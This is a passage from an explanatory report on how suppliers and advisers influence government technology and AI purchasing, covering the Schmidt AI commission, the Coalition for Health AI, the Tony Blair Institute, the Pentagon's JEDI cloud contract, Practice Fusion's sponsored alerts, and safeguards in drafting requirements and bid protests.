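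Schmidt kept investing in AI while he led the commission. Newsio (2022) carried a CNBC report that he had put money into Beacon, a company that uses AI to manage freight, and then into several other AI start-ups. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any law or ethics rule. In a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2022) cited reporting by the news site Protocol on Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. The firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for work worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission.

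None of this reporting shows that the commission's advice won any of these companies a contract. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had complied fully with the rules, according to a copy of the CNBC story under the name Common Dreams (2024). That may well be true, because a recommendation to spend more on AI across the government is probably too broad to be a "particular matter" that requires recusal.

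Schmidt had told the government about Beacon, but the public didn't know. He filed a 38-page financial disclosure, much longer than the other commissioners' disclosures, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for records. Walter Shaub, a former head of the government's ethics office, told CNBC that someone steering government policy on AI should not also be investing in it. He said Schmidt could at least have made the investments public or released the whole disclosure. Readers of the commission's report could then have compared its recommendations with its chairman's investments.

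The commission also tried to keep its meetings private. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 and received more than 100 briefings, all without public notice or access. A commentator quoted in Lawfare said outsiders knew only that appointed people had met to discuss AI. EPIC sued in September 2019, and that December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission had to answer Freedom of Information Act requests.

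The government then argued that a body subject to that law could not also be an advisory committee, and that the commission was exempt because its members were permanent part-time employees. In June 2020 McFadden rejected both arguments. Congress had made the commissioners temporary employees, and the law that created the commission exempted a cybersecurity body from the advisory committee act but not this one. The commission announced its first public meeting for July 20, 2020, according to EPIC (2020). The two sides settled a year later, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported.

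The lawsuit made public thousands of words of emails, drafts and briefing papers, but some of the access came late. The commission sent Congress an interim report before it held a public meeting. One of the released papers, an outside presentation on AI in the workplace, shows that the commission heard an endorsement of job-screening tools such as HireVue, but it does not show that anyone acted on it.

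Some recommendations in the commission's final report, published in March 2021, could make it harder for suppliers to sell AI to the government. They included risk assessments of government AI and an independent auditor for AI systems. EPIC welcomed these safeguards but objected that the report proposed no binding limits on AI use. The report also recommended doubling federal spending on AI research, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

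Tracing the money from that recommendation is difficult. Warren's letter identified $75 million in the Senate's version of the 2023 defense bill for carrying out the commission's recommendations, which is less than a quarter of one percent of $32 billion. Schmidt claimed much more, saying the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". His claim, like the railroad lawyer's letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission, is an interested person's account. *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, concluded from meeting records and lobbying disclosures that Schmidt and his associates had played a major role in a law subsidizing the US semiconductor industry, and that companies in his investment network could benefit. But the fact that they could benefit doesn't show that Congress would have passed a different law without him.

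In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended that the Pentagon use "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most contracting rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards that year and 7,400 in 2024, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements a preferred way to buy software.

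Yet government buyers had supported the idea before the board did. Congress had already allowed the Pentagon to move successful prototypes bought this way straight into production. Lauren Dailey, a Pentagon procurement specialist, noticed the provision and built a faster buying process around it. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, also encouraged these agreements in some cases.

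Kendall qualified his support, however, warning that the agreements could enable sweetheart deals and make it hard to hold a contractor to its promises. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had. Independent support extends only to using the agreements in some cases, so supplier influence is most plausible where they are preferred for nearly all software.

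The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) with the commission's vice chair and its executive director. SCSP is the nonprofit whose trade fair the defense AI company Rhombus Power sponsored. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to senators, Schmidt described it as a nonpartisan group that makes recommendations on American competitiveness. A fund named after Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, pays for it. Because SCSP is private, it can give much the same kind of advice as the commission did without opening its meetings or records.

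Its trade fair does invite the public. The 2024 event had 156 exhibitors and drew more than 10,000 people, according to SCSP. Fortune (2025) described the following year's fair as part of Schmidt's effort to bring Silicon Valley and Washington together. The Pentagon still takes advice directly from investors, too. The 15 people it appointed to its Defense Policy Board in the summer of 2026 include Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in defense technology, and Theo Wold of Palantir.

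### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group that began in 2021, brought together hospitals, technology companies and professional societies. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in the medical journal *JAMA*. The labs would check AI products against agreed standards of safety, fairness and effectiveness before hospitals bought them. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

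Most hospitals cannot test AI products themselves, and the Biden administration said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do it for them. Two senior federal health officials joined the coalition's board as nonvoting members: Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health technology policy, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA. They gave the coalition early notice of officials' concerns and made a private group look semi-official.

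The main charge against the coalition was that large companies would judge their smaller rivals. Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic were prominent in the coalition, and some of the assurance labs might have been at academic medical centers. A medical center developing its own tool for detecting sepsis could have delayed a start-up's competing tool or learned how it worked. In May 2024 Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the labs showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", Gizmodo reported. She and three other House Republicans later made the same charge in a letter to Tripathi, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz agreed with them, but it invests in health start-ups and so had a stake in the outcome.

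The coalition replied that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller health care providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*. Anderson has said the coalition was never a regulator or gatekeeper and had met officials at their request. A broad membership is a good answer to the complaint that start-ups could not join, but it does not settle who would have run the tests or whether a lab could have judged a product that competed with its owner's.

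At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from the coalition's member organizations were still asking how labs would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay the labs. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be working by the end of the year.

The proposal reached government policy documents. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of labs, though Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. The department's strategic plan for AI, published in January 2025, cited the coalition's *JAMA* article, which is much better evidence of influence than a similar idea appearing in both documents. But the plan said only that the department might support public-private testing, and the department never made the labs a requirement.

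People with no AI product to sell also supported independent testing. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, promoted the labs in speeches, although one of his officials had sat on the coalition's board. Other regulated industries already used outside testers, and the American Heart Association has since started a smaller laboratory for heart disease tools with a company, Dandelion Health. Support for testing can therefore be explained without capture. The dispute was over the coalition's role in organizing the testers. The two officials had a conflict of interest there, because their department was considering outside testing while they sat on the board of the group most likely to benefit. Both left the board in July 2024, a month after Republican lawmakers questioned the arrangement.

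According to Anderson, the labs failed for a more ordinary reason. Hospitals told him early in 2025 that they were more worried about monitoring the AI they already had. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The coalition announced a change of direction only in June, when it began promoting companies that help hospitals manage AI. One of these, BeeKeeper AI, tested heart failure models on hospitals' data, much as a lab would have.

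Political opposition peaked after the original plan was no longer going ahead. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked the coalition in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They said the department would not let it act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". O'Neill also called it a potential "cartel" that start-ups might feel they had to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. The critics were right that the design was vulnerable to capture, but no network ever operated, so nobody can show that it kept a rival out of the market.

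The coalition remains active, increasingly as an adviser to states and local agencies. In January 2026 CHAI presented its work to a Minnesota health department group on AI. In July it launched a program to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August it added a cybersecurity work group (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). By December Anderson was arguing that state testing programs could supply the missing proof that health AI works (interview with Hughes, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

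Agencies that use this advice should ask about the coalition's income. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee. Neither side has published the terms. The coalition also recommends companies to its members. If any of those companies share revenue with it, the coalition has a financial reason to favor them, and a state agency needs to know that before it shortlists suppliers.

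### The Tony Blair Institute and British digital ID

Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, runs an institute that advises governments around the world. Its best-known supporter is Larry Ellison, founder of the database and cloud company Oracle. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that Ellison's foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

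The institute says Ellison is one of many major funders, that it ringfences donations and that it does not promote Oracle's commercial interests. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) puts Ellison's contribution at $130 million between 2021 and 2023, with another $218 million pledged. If the first sum was spread evenly over those three years, it came to about $43 million a year, or 30 percent of the institute's 2023 turnover of $145.3 million. The institute had other income, but losing Ellison's donations would have hurt its finances.

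Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former staff of the institute, most of them anonymously. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like selling technology. One person sat on the boards of both organizations. The reporters found no suggestion of illegality. Staff who left unhappy may be overrepresented in the interviews. The documents the reporters obtained are stronger evidence because they show how the institute's advice reached officials.

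The best-documented example concerns health records. In May 2024 the institute proposed creating a "single front door" to National Health Service data and moving the data outside the health service, under government control. After Labour won the July election, the institute's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, joined a government working group on data and technology. The government's ten-year health plan then included both ideas. But there was independent support here too. In November 2024 a review led by the epidemiologist Cathie Sudlow recommended a national health data service. The government also chose Wellcome, a medical research charity, to host the new service, so Oracle did not get that role.

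Other advice was closer to Oracle's business. In August 2024 the institute found "good reasons" to build digital health records on a system that Oracle already ran, and described using a rival Palantir system as "a controversial option". There are ordinary reasons to build on an existing system, and Palantir's had drawn opposition from privacy groups. But the paper compared two suppliers while the founder of one, Oracle, provided a large part of the institute's funding. An official should have asked someone without that tie to repeat the comparison.

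The institute also placed staff inside government, paying Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked in the technology department on the government's plan for AI. In May 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told officials to work with the institute on a national data library and attached the institute's initial work on the project. The government replied that it consults a wide range of people and publishes details of meetings, though those details would not show who wrote the first draft.

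The evidence of influence is weaker for digital ID than for health records, even though digital ID looks like the clearest match between advice and policy. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national scheme in September 2025, 48 hours after the institute published a report calling for one, according to Democracy for Sale's *Tony Blair*. No government designs such a scheme in two days, so that report cannot have caused the decision. The institute may have helped persuade ministers over the preceding months, or it may have timed the report for an announcement it expected.

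Ellison's money probably didn't give Blair the idea of ID cards. The Nerve, although highly critical of the policy, traces Blair's interest in them to the 1990s, and his government started an ID card program that its successors abolished in 2011. Ellison held similar views independently and offered to help pay for an American ID card after the September 11 attacks. But his money could amplify Blair's existing conviction. The institute grew from about 200 staff to more than 900, and few other British think tanks could match its volume of research and access to ministers.

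Opponents also made claims without evidence. Social media posts said a company founded by Blair's son Euan had won the work. Full Fact's fact check *Has Euan Blair's company Multiverse been chosen to run the government's new digital ID scheme* found that it had not. Claims like this make it easier for an institute to dismiss reasonable questions about its funding.

Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the digital ID card scheme, and the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped it in July 2026. It would have cost £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The institute had also failed to win the argument over how to present the scheme. Starmer promoted the card partly as a way to combat illegal working, while the institute warned in March 2026 that framing digital ID mainly as enforcement "risks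 narrowing its coalition", as quoted by The Sociable.

In September 2026 Britain's public spending watchdog said that digital identity could improve services and reduce fraud (Burt, 2026, *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations*). The watchdog sells nothing and takes no money from Ellison, so this is independent support for part of the institute's case. But it wanted the government to build on what already existed, which falls well short of endorsing a new £1.8 billion program.

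Work on a government digital wallet continues, and members of Parliament are still debating how it should fit with private identity services (Burt, 2026, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*). Official guidance indicates that only the government's wallet will hold primary credentials, the original digital versions of official documents, and that private companies will get only credentials derived from them (Burt, 2026, *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*). That choice disappoints companies that sell identity wallets, so it is hard to attribute to their influence. A company that sells databases and cloud computing, such as Oracle, could profit from either arrangement.

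## Writing the requirement and scoring the bids

An agency has to turn the advice it takes into a requirement that bids must satisfy, and whoever writes that requirement can decide the competition before any company bids. If the requirement describes one supplier's product, an evaluation board that scores every bid honestly will still choose that supplier.

Most of the wording that favors one supplier also has a legitimate use.

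| Wording | Who gains | When it is fair | More open wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT licenses for all caseworkers" | The named brand | Staff need more copies of a product they already use | "An assistant that drafts letters from case notes" |
| "Must accept files of 2,000 pages" | The one product with that feature | The agency has files that long | "Must answer questions correctly about our 40 longest files" |
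| "Must already serve 5 million users" | The largest companies | Demand will be that high from the first day | "Must pass a test at our expected peak load" |
| "Must run on our current cloud" | The installed supplier and its partners | Moving the data would be dangerous or very costly | "Must exchange data with our systems, at a price the bidder states" |

A narrow requirement can be fair, so it does not prove capture. It helps to count how many products qualify, then ask whether the agency can justify its threshold by the work it does. For example, an office with 3,000 users would struggle to explain why a supplier needs 5 million users.

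### How scoring weights pick the winner

Favoritism toward a vendor is harder to spot in scoring weights than in a requirement that names a brand. Suppose two companies bid to supply an AI system, and the evaluators score them out of 100 on quality, price and integration with the agency's existing software. A lower price earns a higher price score.

| | Quality | Price | Integration | Total with weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent | Total with weights of 45, 25 and 30 percent |
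|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 70 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 66 |
| Bidder B | 65 | 70 | 95 | 70 | 75.25 |

Under the first set of weights, A earns 35 points for quality, 36 for price and 4 for integration, and wins 75 to 70. Under the second set, B wins 75.25 to 66 with the same bids. A much smaller shift in the weights would also have made B win. If quality stays at 50 percent, B wins once integration counts for 17 percent and price for 33.

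Integration scores tend to favor the company that supplied the existing software. An agency can often drop the score and instead add the cost of connecting each new system to its bid price. If company A bids $8 million and needs $1 million of connecting work, while company B bids $10 million and needs none, the agency can compare $9 million with $10 million. Any remaining weights should be final before bids arrive. Officials can test them on invented bids to see which kind of company the weights favor. Many US agencies publish only the order of importance of their criteria, without percentages, which leaves evaluators more discretion.

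### Organizational conflicts of interest

Recusal deals with an official's personal conflict, but a company can have an organizational conflict of interest, in which its other work gives it an unfair advantage in competing for a contract or makes its advice unreliable. GAO and the courts distinguish three kinds.

| Conflict | What happens | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A company helps write the requirement for a contract it could win | A consultancy specifies a fraud detector of the kind its subsidiary sells | Bar the company from the later contract |
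| Unequal access to information | A company's government work gives it nonpublic information that helps its bid | A help-desk contractor can read the agency's budget for a new AI system | Separate the staff who know from those who bid, or tell every bidder |
| Impaired objectivity | A company has to judge its own products or interests | The company testing a model also earns money reselling it | Give the judging to someone else |

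Separating staff addresses only unequal access to information. It does not correct a slanted requirement that the agency has already adopted, or stop a company from profiting from the result of its own evaluation.

The traditional US rule also leaves a gap. A contractor that prepares complete specifications for an existing product generally may not supply that product for a time afterward, but the rule exempts a company that describes its own product at the government's request. A vendor that suggests requirements in response to a market survey can therefore usually still bid, while a consultant paid to write the same requirements might be barred.

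These conflict rules are in Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government buying, which the Trump administration is rewriting. Congress ordered an update of the conflict rules in 2022. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed one in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) on January 15, 2025, days before the change of administration. The administration's rewrite of the whole FAR began that spring. During fiscal 2025, the council in charge of the FAR issued interim text to replace every part of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

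Formal rulemaking started in June 2026, when OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. That release covered twenty parts, including those on competition, acquisition planning and market research, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. It also included Part 3, on personal conflicts and improper business practices, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information*. The release did not include Part 9, so it left organizational conflicts under the interim text. The three categories of organizational conflict will probably outlast any rewording because they come from decisions about real contracts. In the meantime, an agency worried about a particular company can write the restriction into the contract.

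### Suppliers consulted before a tender

European law treats consulting suppliers as useful and excluding them from bidding as a last resort. In 2005 the European Court of Justice rejected a Belgian rule that automatically barred any company that had helped prepare a contract from bidding for it. The court held that such a company must have a chance to show that its earlier work did not distort competition.

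The EU's 2014 procurement directive turned that ruling into a procedure. A public buyer may consult suppliers before a tender. If one of them later bids, the buyer must give the other bidders the relevant information from the consultation and enough time to use it. The buyer may exclude that supplier only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and must first let the supplier respond. The buyer must also record the measures it took.

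Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, is similar. A buyer that consults the market must publish a notice of the consultation before the tender, or explain in the tender notice why it did not. It must also prevent participants from gaining an unfair advantage, and exclude a supplier whose advantage it cannot remove. US rules likewise encourage early conversations with suppliers, and require agencies to publish any information from those conversations that bidders need. But they more readily exclude a company that was paid to write the specification.

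When an agency consults a company before buying AI, sharing what the company learned with rival bidders is a better first step than excluding it. The companies that understand an AI product are often the only ones that could sell it, so an agency that excluded every company it consulted might have no good bidders left. But sharing removes only an advantage in information. If a supplier convinced the agency to require a feature that only its product has, rivals will still lose even if they have the meeting notes. Someone with no tie to the supplier also has to check the requirement.

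### The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract is the best-documented American dispute over a slanted technology requirement. The contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, would have moved most Pentagon computing to one company's cloud, partly so that the military could use AI on its data. In September 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan gave the first phase to the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists with commercial experience.

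One member, Deap Ubhi, had worked for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, until January 2016. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) reconstructed what Ubhi did in the fall of 2017.

| Date | Dealings with Amazon | Work on JEDI |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | | Joins the cloud team |
| September 22 | Reopens talks about a job | |
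| October 3 | Commits verbally to returning | Prepares a draft of the problem the cloud should solve |
| October 18 and 19 | | Attends meetings with AWS and then Microsoft about their products |
| October 20 | Applies for the job | |
| October 26 | Has had an offer for a day | Attends a meeting with Google |
| October 27 | Accepts the offer | |
| October 31 | | Steps aside, giving a false reason |
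| November 27 | Starts work at AWS | |

Ubhi told an ethics lawyer that Amazon wanted to buy a restaurant start-up he had founded. Amazon had turned down a deal with the start-up the year before. He declined to speak to the inspector general. Federal prosecutors declined to charge him and did not say why.

The inspector general concluded that Ubhi had broken ethics rules but had not affected the outcome. The Pentagon's contracting officer counted about 100 changes by Ubhi to the problem statement, ranging from punctuation to whole paragraphs, and eight edits to the questionnaire for suppliers, all within two sentences. After returning to AWS, Ubhi worked with start-ups and not on the JEDI bid. AWS employees swore that he had told them nothing useful, though they had an interest in saying so.

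The Pentagon team would probably have chosen to hire a single company even without Ubhi, whom critics suspected of steering it toward that choice. Ubhi and others did argue for a single supplier at a meeting in late October, but officials were still debating the question in April 2018, five months after Ubhi had left. An appeals court later reasoned that the group in charge had leaned toward one supplier before Ubhi was involved. This is weaker evidence, because *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States* (Bruggink, 2019) lists Ubhi among those at the September meeting whose notes first suggest a single supplier.

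### JEDI's entry criteria

The Pentagon set seven pass-or-fail criteria, or "gates", for its JEDI cloud contract. If a bid failed one, the Pentagon rejected it without scoring the rest. One gate required JEDI's unclassified work to be less than half of the bidder's total usage, based on figures for January and February 2018. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that could handle a wartime surge in demand and would keep improving its cloud because it had many commercial customers.

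Another gate required three US data centers at least 150 miles apart, running services that already had a government security approval called FedRAMP Moderate when the company bid. The distance protects against one disaster destroying two sites. The approval was the minimum for the Pentagon's least sensitive data, but the winner would have had to meet stricter rules within 30 days of the award. Having the approval already helped show whether a bidder could do that in time.

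Amazon and Microsoft passed the gates, while Oracle and IBM failed. Two internal documents made the gates look suspicious. In October 2017 the team's lawyer, Sharon Woods, wrote to colleagues that if several cloud companies could meet the metrics, "then we don't get to one." She may have meant that the metrics should rule out all but one company, or only that the choice of metrics would affect whether a single contract was justified. The April 2018 business case listed the gates as a way to avoid delays from too many proposals or from protests. Limiting competition for that reason serves the agency's convenience rather than a need such as a secure data center.

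Suppliers' advice did not help settle how many companies to hire. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle all warned against relying on one provider. AWS argued that a single cloud would be more consistent and easier to maintain, and some others also saw advantages in using one. Each company's position suited what it probably saw as its prospects, although Microsoft went on to win the contract it had argued against.

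The official case for a single supplier rested partly on the contracting officer's estimate that competing each order among several suppliers would cost $127,852, compared with $2,596 under a single contract. She expected to save more than $500 million over ten years, with 4,032 orders a year. But 4,032 orders at those prices would save about $505 million in total, so either the savings were for one year or the number of orders was for all ten. When the inspector general asked for supporting documents, she provided none and said the estimates came from her team's professional experience.

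The inspector general still found the single award lawful and the gates reasonable, but could not determine who had decided to use one supplier. One official said it was Shanahan, who remembered favoring the idea but not deciding it. The contracting officer said it was Ellen Lord, the under secretary for acquisition, but Lord said that others had drafted the justification she signed and that she had not been closely involved for months.

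Ubhi was not the only official with a tie to a bidder. Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official, owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock while she took part in discussions about whether to change the purchase. The inspector general found that she had broken the rules but had not influenced the award. Victor Gavin, a Navy official, attended a strategy meeting after accepting a job at Amazon. An ethics lawyer who did not know he had taken the job had cleared him to attend. Officials therefore had ties to both finalists, which makes a plot on behalf of Amazon alone less likely but reflects poorly on the Pentagon's screening.

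### Oracle's lawsuits and the cancellation

Oracle challenged the requirement at GAO in August 2018, lost, and sued that December. It lost the lawsuit too, although Judge Bruggink agreed with it on an important legal point. US law generally bars very large contracts for future orders with a single company, and Lord had relied on the exception for contracts in which every task has a fixed price. Bruggink held that JEDI did not qualify, because it let the supplier add services that did not yet exist and so had no price.

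But Oracle admitted that it had not met the data center gate when bids were due. Bruggink found that the Pentagon would have demanded at least the same security from several suppliers, so Oracle would have failed either way and the legal error had not harmed it. The Federal Circuit's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2020) upheld this decision. The court agreed that some of the officials' conduct was "troubling", but held that a conflict of interest invalidates a contract only if the conflict materially affected it. Judges also defer to a contracting officer's rational finding that there was no such effect. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), Oracle asked the Supreme Court whether courts should defer in this way when an official has broken the criminal law on conflicts. The Court declined to hear the case.

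The standard makes sense for a public buyer, since otherwise a minor official's misconduct could end a contract that thousands of people depend on. Its weakness is that the contracting officer whose purchase is being challenged makes the key finding. In this case she first cleared Ubhi in July 2018 without knowing about the job talks. She reopened the question in February 2019, after Oracle had sued and Amazon had told her that Ubhi's reason for stepping aside was false.

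Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump's hostility toward its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. The evaluators told the inspector general that nobody had pressured them. But government lawyers stopped senior officials from answering questions about the White House, so the inspector general could not rule out contacts at a higher level. In February 2020 a judge halted work on the contract because Amazon was likely to show an error in one part of the evaluation.

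The Pentagon canceled JEDI on July 6, 2021, about two months after the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*. The Pentagon said the long-delayed contract no longer met its needs, in a statement quoted in Nix and Capaccio's *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (2021). CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* attributes the decision to the prospect of more delay, but also notes that the cloud market and the Pentagon's plans had changed since 2018.

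In December 2022 Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon won shares of JEDI's $9 billion replacement (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). When it cancelled JEDI seventeen months earlier, the Pentagon had said that only Amazon and Microsoft could meet its needs. JEDI's gate criteria may have reflected a real difference between companies in 2018, but that difference was temporary, and the contract could have lasted until about 2029.

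Admitting more companies has not spread the work evenly. By September 2026 the Pentagon had ordered about $1 billion of services under JEDI's replacement. Amazon had 55 percent of that and Microsoft 28 percent, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Together, the two companies that passed JEDI's gates had 83 percent of the orders by value. They may have better products, or military offices may be staying with the clouds they already know.

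The next contract, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, is still open only to US companies that run clouds on a very large scale. Its tasks include moving data and applications out of a supplier's cloud in standard formats, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*. The Pentagon now also plans a separate contract for smaller providers, with a final call for bids expected in early 2027.

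### Practice Fusion's sponsored alert

An outside company can also shape the rules inside a product without the buyer knowing. Practice Fusion sold medical records software that displayed alerts to help doctors choose a treatment. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

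Practice Fusion admitted asking the opioid maker Purdue Pharma for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Purdue's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and both companies expected it to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert as a good return on Purdue's investment. Purdue pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included these payments.

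The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had similar arrangements for 13 other alerts, which the company did not admit. Drug companies allegedly chose the medical guidelines behind alerts, decided which patients would trigger them, and in some cases wrote the text doctors saw.

The Practice Fusion case was a kickback scheme, not a rigged tender, but a hospital buying an AI assistant faces the same danger that someone with a financial interest will shape its recommendations. A requirement that the assistant "recommend treatment according to clinical guidelines" lets the supplier choose the guidelines. The buyer should name the guidelines or require each bidder to disclose who wrote and paid for every rule that affects a recommendation. Practice Fusion's settlement included a stronger safeguard, requiring an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw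 it.

Practice Fusion also allegedly lied to meet a government requirement. Its software had to be certified as letting doctors export their patients' records in a standard format. Some versions could not do this, and the company later disabled the feature. A written promise that a product meets a requirement is poor evidence, so buyers should ask to see important features work before they award a contract.

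### A procedure for drafting a requirement

JEDI's planners took many of the steps that guides to good procurement recommend, but the order of those steps also matters. The planners met several suppliers, published two drafts and wrote reasons for each gate. However, Tim Van Name, the Defense Digital Service's deputy director, signed the memo containing those reasons only three days before the final request for bids. The gates had appeared in a draft months earlier, and the Pentagon had changed little even though many companies had questioned them.

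1. Describe the problem and the result the agency wants before meeting suppliers. "Cut the average time to answer a benefits letter from 20 days to 10, with no more errors than now" leaves room for AI, ordinary software or more staff.
2. Keep a log of every contact with a supplier, including its date, who attended, what the supplier proposed and any text it sent. Include calls from advisers and former officials.
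3. Ask several suppliers the same questions, and publish the facts about the agency's needs that come up in the conversations.
4. Name an official as the author of each criterion. Record the reason for it, any supplier that suggested it, and how many products would pass.
5. Decide whether a bidder must meet each criterion when it bids, when it wins or when the system goes live.
6. Publish the draft with its weights, and answer each serious objection in writing.
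7. Have someone with no tie to a likely bidder review the file and sign it before the final version goes out.

A record for one criterion can be short. It might read, "Maria Lopez, records manager, requires the system to read handwritten forms, because 30 percent of claims arrive on paper. Supplier X raised the issue on March 4. Four known products can do it." A reviewer can check the 30 percent figure and call the other three companies. If the record lists only Supplier X's product as qualifying, Lopez has to explain why the agency cannot type up the forms or send them to a separate scanning service.

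Naming the author of each requirement matters most when something goes wrong. Nobody could say who had decided on a single supplier for JEDI, so nobody could examine that person's reasons or ties to vendors. Naming an author also protects junior staff, because a senior official who wants to add a criterion has to sign for it.

When a requirement is based on results, a vague goal such as "improve the service" moves discretion from the person writing the requirement to the people scoring the bids, who could be just as biased. The goal needs a number and a method of measurement, and the agency should choose both itself. Publishing drafts also takes time, and companies may speak less freely if they expect rivals to read their ideas. The agency can keep trade secrets and prices private while publishing what it said about its own needs. For a small purchase, a one-page file with the log and the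 reasons would be enough.

### Bid protests as a check

A company that believes a requirement or an award is unfair can file a bid protest, usually with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. Protests have an advantage over most other checks because the protester knows the market and stands to gain from finding a fault. They can also make documents public, and much of what the public knows about the internal messages on JEDI comes from Oracle's lawsuit.

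GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *Examining GAO's Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Bid Protest Statistics*. It decided 380 on the merits and upheld 53 of those, or 14 percent. GAO also reports an "effectiveness rate" of 52 percent. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that this is how often the protesting company got some relief, including when the agency agreed to corrective action before a ruling. The rate is not the share of challenged purchases that were biased, since an agency may correct a scoring error, or reopen a file because that is quicker than defending it, and then choose the same winner.

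Bid protest filings have fallen by 39 percent since 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. Congress nevertheless used the 2026 defense authorization act to add a "loser pays" provision, which penalizes unsuccessful protesters in certain circumstances. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), a Washington Technology article by lawyers at Covington & Burling, argues that the figures show no wave of frivolous protests. The firm earns money from contractors' disputes, but the falling numbers support the lawyers' argument. A penalty could discourage a small AI company with a good case more than it discourages Amazon or Oracle.

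Protests are a weaker check on the requirement than on the award. A company generally has to challenge the terms before bids are due, when it may know little about how officials wrote them. It must also show that the error hurt its own chances, a rule the law firm Wiley illustrates with Oracle's case in *Lack of Prejudice Will Sink Even A Meritorious Protest*. If a gate excludes a company and the court upholds the gate, the company usually can't win on anything else that was wrong with the purchase, because it would have lost anyway. A narrow requirement can therefore exclude a competitor and also defeat the protest of the only company with a reason to complain.

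Protesters also have their own interests. Oracle wanted a share of the contract, and its broadest claim, that officials had rigged the competition for Amazon, fits poorly with Microsoft's victory. Protests by Oracle and then Amazon helped delay a cloud that the military said it urgently needed. The delay let the Pentagon reconsider a ten-year commitment to one supplier, but that is not what the protest system was designed to do.

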